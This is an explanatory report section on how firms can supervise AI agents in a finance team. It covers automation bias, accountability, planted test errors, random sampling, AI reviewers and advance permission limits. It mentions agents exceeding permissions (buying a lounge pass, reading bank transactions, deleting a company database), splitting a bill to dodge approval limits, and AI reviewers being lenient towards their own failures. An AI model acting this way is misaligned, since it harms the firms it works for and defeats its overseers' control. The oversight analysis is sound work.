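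Defenders of naming a responsible person reply that the law should also require that person to have authority and resources. Much of it already does, at least on paper. The AI Act requires that human overseers have authority and support, and FINRA's rule requires that supervisors have authority and suitable qualifications. The British test is what someone in the manager's position could reasonably have done. If a senior manager wrote to the board that her staff could read only a quarter of the packets, and the board refused to pay for more reviewers or reduce the number of payments, her letter would be good evidence that she took reasonable steps, and it would also be evidence against the board.

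She would have to be willing to write it, though. A manager who slows the payment run or rejects an agent that her superiors like may get a worse appraisal, whatever authority the rules give her. The Platform Work Directive addresses this risk most directly of these regimes, by protecting overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing their job, but it does not cover managers in an ordinary finance department.

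## Which changes make supervision of mixed teams work better?

The law can require a manager to check an agent's work, but telling people to check does little to make them better at it. In a second flight-simulator experiment, Skitka gave one group of students the usual instructions, told another group that they must verify the automated aid's messages, and taught a third about the errors people tend to make with such aids. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions. The order to verify made no significant difference (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages. Teaching students about the errors cut the average to 2.59, but it did not help them notice events the aid failed to announce.

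Such training is probably cheap enough to be worth giving, though the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Researchers have tested several more demanding remedies, but few of those tests involved AI agents. The literature on limits that firms place on agents in advance consists mostly of recommendations, supported by one recent experiment.

### Holding managers accountable for how they check

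A manager who expects to explain her decisions has a reason to check more carefully, which should help her catch errors she would otherwise miss because she didn't look. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their work in a flight simulator. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the automation. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task, where accountability removed the extra errors that came with a less reliable aid.

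The evidence that accountability helps is weaker for professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable in a simulated cockpit, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before they decide, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to explain how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. People who learn of it afterwards tend to defend what they have already done. A finance director could therefore tell the manager at the start of the month that they will discuss five randomly chosen packets, and then ask how she checked each one.

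Judging a manager only by outcomes can reward luck. Suppose the invoice agent makes a serious mistake on one packet in 200, and the manager signs 100 packets a month without reading them. She has about a 61% chance of a month with no serious mistakes. After such a month, a director who looked only at the payments would think she was checking well.

Asking about the process does not always help either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found that having people justify how they reached a judgment changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*). *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A manager whose director championed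 the AI agent may likewise emphasise evidence that it works.

None of these experiments involved a language model. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. Managers may also reject good advice in order to look independent, as workers in Almog's experiment seemed to do. The director should ask the manager to justify rejecting the agent's recommendations as well as accepting them.

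### Making the manager think before she sees the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason about a decision before they can complete it, such as a checklist. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether three of them reduce automation bias. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

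The table shows how people did on the questions where the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

People gave more than three times as many correct answers when they were forced to think, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

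Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not like them significantly less on average. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. A firm that asks its managers which review screen they prefer may therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

Forcing may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. Overall, participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. If forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the rest, presumably because participants rejected good suggestions. On these rough figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An invoice agent that is wrong on 2%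 of packets is far below that threshold, so the manager should save the extra step for packets where the agent often fails or where an error would be very expensive.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* by asking 214 people to review a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

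The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the study does not show that looking for assumptions works better than asking no questions. The paper's adjusted analysis ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy, but it also reverses which tasks people found harder, so it may contain a coding error. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a remedy because people like it.

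For an invoice, the manager might ask what has to be true for the payment to be correct. One answer is that nobody has already paid the bill, so she would look up earlier payments. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the missed defects followed checks that could not have revealed them, so a question that points to the right check may help more than a general instruction to think.

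### Planted errors and random samples

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and rare targets are easy to miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a recorded image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. This method makes targets more common, gives screeners frequent feedback and measures their performance, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* A screener who reports the false weapon learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

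Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, so its popularity does not prove that it helps screeners find real weapons. But in a 2007 paper on laboratory experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again.

A finance department could copy this by having an internal auditor add 20 false packets to the manager's queue each month, such as a duplicate bill with a new number or an invoice with an altered bank account. Each would need the agent's usual confident memo, or she would recognise it as a test. The payment software would have to remove the false packets before sending any money, because she would miss some.

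Suppose she catches 12 of the 20. Her detection rate is about 60%, although with so few tests it could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If she also found six real errors that month, her packets probably contained about ten, and she missed about four. The auditor should also count the good packets she queried, to find out whether she needs to object sooner or learn more about the invoices.

Planting errors may also change how readily a manager queries packets. Suppose 1,000 packets contain ten real errors, and the 20 planted ones raise the share of bad packets from 1% to about 3%. Suppose also that her ability to tell good packets from bad, d′, is 2.6, and that missing an error is 19 times as bad as making a needless query. If she treats planted errors as being as important as real ones and lowers her threshold for querying to match, her detection rate rises from about 74% to 86%. She also queries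 6.6% of good packets instead of 2.7%, or about 39 more a month. The extra queries are wasteful if her threshold was already right, so planting makes most sense when she has come to overestimate the agent's reliability.

One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that finding an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify. The researchers do not know how long such renewed attention lasts. A planted error might have the same effect without the harm of a real one. But the auditor can plant only faults that someone has thought of, and if these are easier to spot than real ones, the manager's score will be too high.

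Random sampling can find faults that nobody predicted. A clerk could recheck a random selection of signed packets from the original documents, without seeing the agent's memo. If the clerk finds no errors in *n* packets, the error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, assuming he catches every error. For 150 packets, that limit is 2%, but it rises to about 2.9% if he catches only 70% of errors.

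### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of errors, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated. They usually catch less because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. They may also put in less effort when each expects the other to check. The table uses invented figures to show both effects.

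| Each reviewer's detection rate | Errors caught, unrelated misses | Errors caught, correlated misses (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as when working alone | 84% | 72% |
| 45%, because each relies on the other | 70% | 57% |

In the worst case, two reviewers catch slightly fewer errors than one who takes full responsibility. Psychologists call the loss of effort when people share a task social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The second crew member in Skitka's own simulator may have failed to help partly because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Second reviewers in offices usually have other work too.

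The finance team could reduce the problem by giving the two reviewers different things to check. One might check the supplier's identity and bank details, while the other checks the amount and earlier payments. Neither would see the other's decision before making one. This follows from the arithmetic, but these experiments did not test it.

An AI reviewer does not get bored, but it may share the agent's faults, and models in CoworkerBench were often lenient towards their own failures. A better reviewer is a model from another developer that works from the original documents. Even when an AI reviewer spots a problem, the person it alerts may approve the action anyway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of emails and travel.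 The agent took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went too far, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

For one group, a second AI model reviewed each action before the agent took it. The reviewer saw the task and a neutral description of the action, but not the agent's dialogue. It allowed eight necessary actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in a group that had to approve or refuse every action. The reviewer therefore saved each person eight decisions but did not lead people to refuse more of the actions that went too far. Seven scripted actions are too few to show how reliable such a reviewer would be.

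### Limits set before work starts

Yan also tested rules set in advance. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
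| AI reviewer goes first | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Their "never" rules stopped every excessive action they covered, but people set only 16 of them.

Some approvals were reasonable, since many users would welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61%. But no real money was at stake. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

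The results suggest that a firm should ban the most dangerous actions itself instead of leaving each manager to choose "ask", and should remove the agent's access to those actions where it can. In a separate test by Yan, an AI that sorted software tools into categories for such rules failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Diomidis Spinellis draws lessons from two failures of human delegation. At Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995, Nick Leeson could hide his losses because he effectively controlled both the trading and the back office that processed it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. Boeing outsourced major sections of its 787 aircraft and lost much of its ability to see and fix problems at their source. The programme ran nearly three years late.

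The Barings case is a reason for the finance team not to let one agent both prepare payments and reconcile the accounts. The Boeing case is a reason to have the clerks process some invoices by hand, so that someone can still judge the agent's work. Spinellis recommends giving agents bounded, observable and reversible tasks with objective checks, and not leaving irreversible financial transactions to them. These measures are sensible inferences from history, but they have not been tested.

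Narrow permissions can still fail if an agent combines allowed steps into something nobody authorised, as Tech Policy Press describes. For example, an agent allowed to approve bills under $500 might split a $2,000 bill into five smaller ones. To prevent this, the firm would need to limit the total paid to each supplier as well as the size of each payment.

Staged autonomy addresses misplaced trust by giving an agent more freedom only after it has done well. Participants in the Team Agent study wanted this, and Fortune (2025) recommends starting with less critical tasks. Diya Jolly of the accounting-software company Xero told Fortune (2026) that an agent can "go pretty far" when its work has a clear right answer, but that it is hard to remove the human when a decision involves judgement. A firm should therefore expand an agent's autonomy one kind of task at a time. It should not let an agent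 handle disputed invoices just because the agent has a good record on electricity bills, and it should test the agent again after a model update.

The 2025 Fortune article also recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner, "not a committee". This addresses the accountability gap only if the owner has power over the agent. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. That would not have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds. A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem before the damage is done, so risky actions also need a delay or a way to undo them.

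### A plan for the finance team

The finance team could combine these remedies as follows, assuming it handles about 1,000 packets a month.

| What the firm does | Failure it addresses | Support | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the agent access to bank details, and delays payments by two days | Harm before anyone can intervene | Recommended; firm bans worked in one simulation | Harm built from permitted steps |
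| Lets the agent schedule a type of invoice alone only after 150 clean checks, and repeats them after each model update | Misplaced trust | Recommended | Rare faults, and updates nobody announces |
| Has the manager check the order and past payments before she opens the agent's memo on large bills and new suppliers | Errors missed in checking | Tested on simpler tasks, with mixed results | Routine packets |
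| Plants 20 false packets a month | Fading vigilance | Tested in laboratories and used in airports | Faults nobody thought to plant |
| Has a clerk recheck 40 random signed packets a month | Errors that nobody noticed | Statistical reasoning | Most one-off errors |
| Names the manager as the agent's owner, with the power to stop it and a deputy when she is away | Nobody answerable | Recommended | Changes only the supplier can make |
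| Discusses five random packets with the manager each month | Too little effort in checking | Tested, with mixed results | Faults she lacks the skill to see |

At six minutes a packet, the random sample takes the clerk four hours a month. The plan is much better at finding recurring faults than isolated mistakes. A single small duplicate payment would probably still get through, because a sample of 40 from 1,000 packets has only a 4% chance of including it. If a faulty matching rule produced 25 duplicates in a month, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one, and the manager could then correct the rule.

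The plan also does not prevent unfair blame. After a double payment, the finance director could still reprimand the clerk who forwarded the invoice. Before disciplining anyone, the firm could require a record of what each person could see and change at the time, but nobody has tested whether such a record would change the director's mind. Naming the manager as owner would also not help if her bonus depended on how quickly the team pays its bills, because she would have a financial reason not to use her power to stop the agent.
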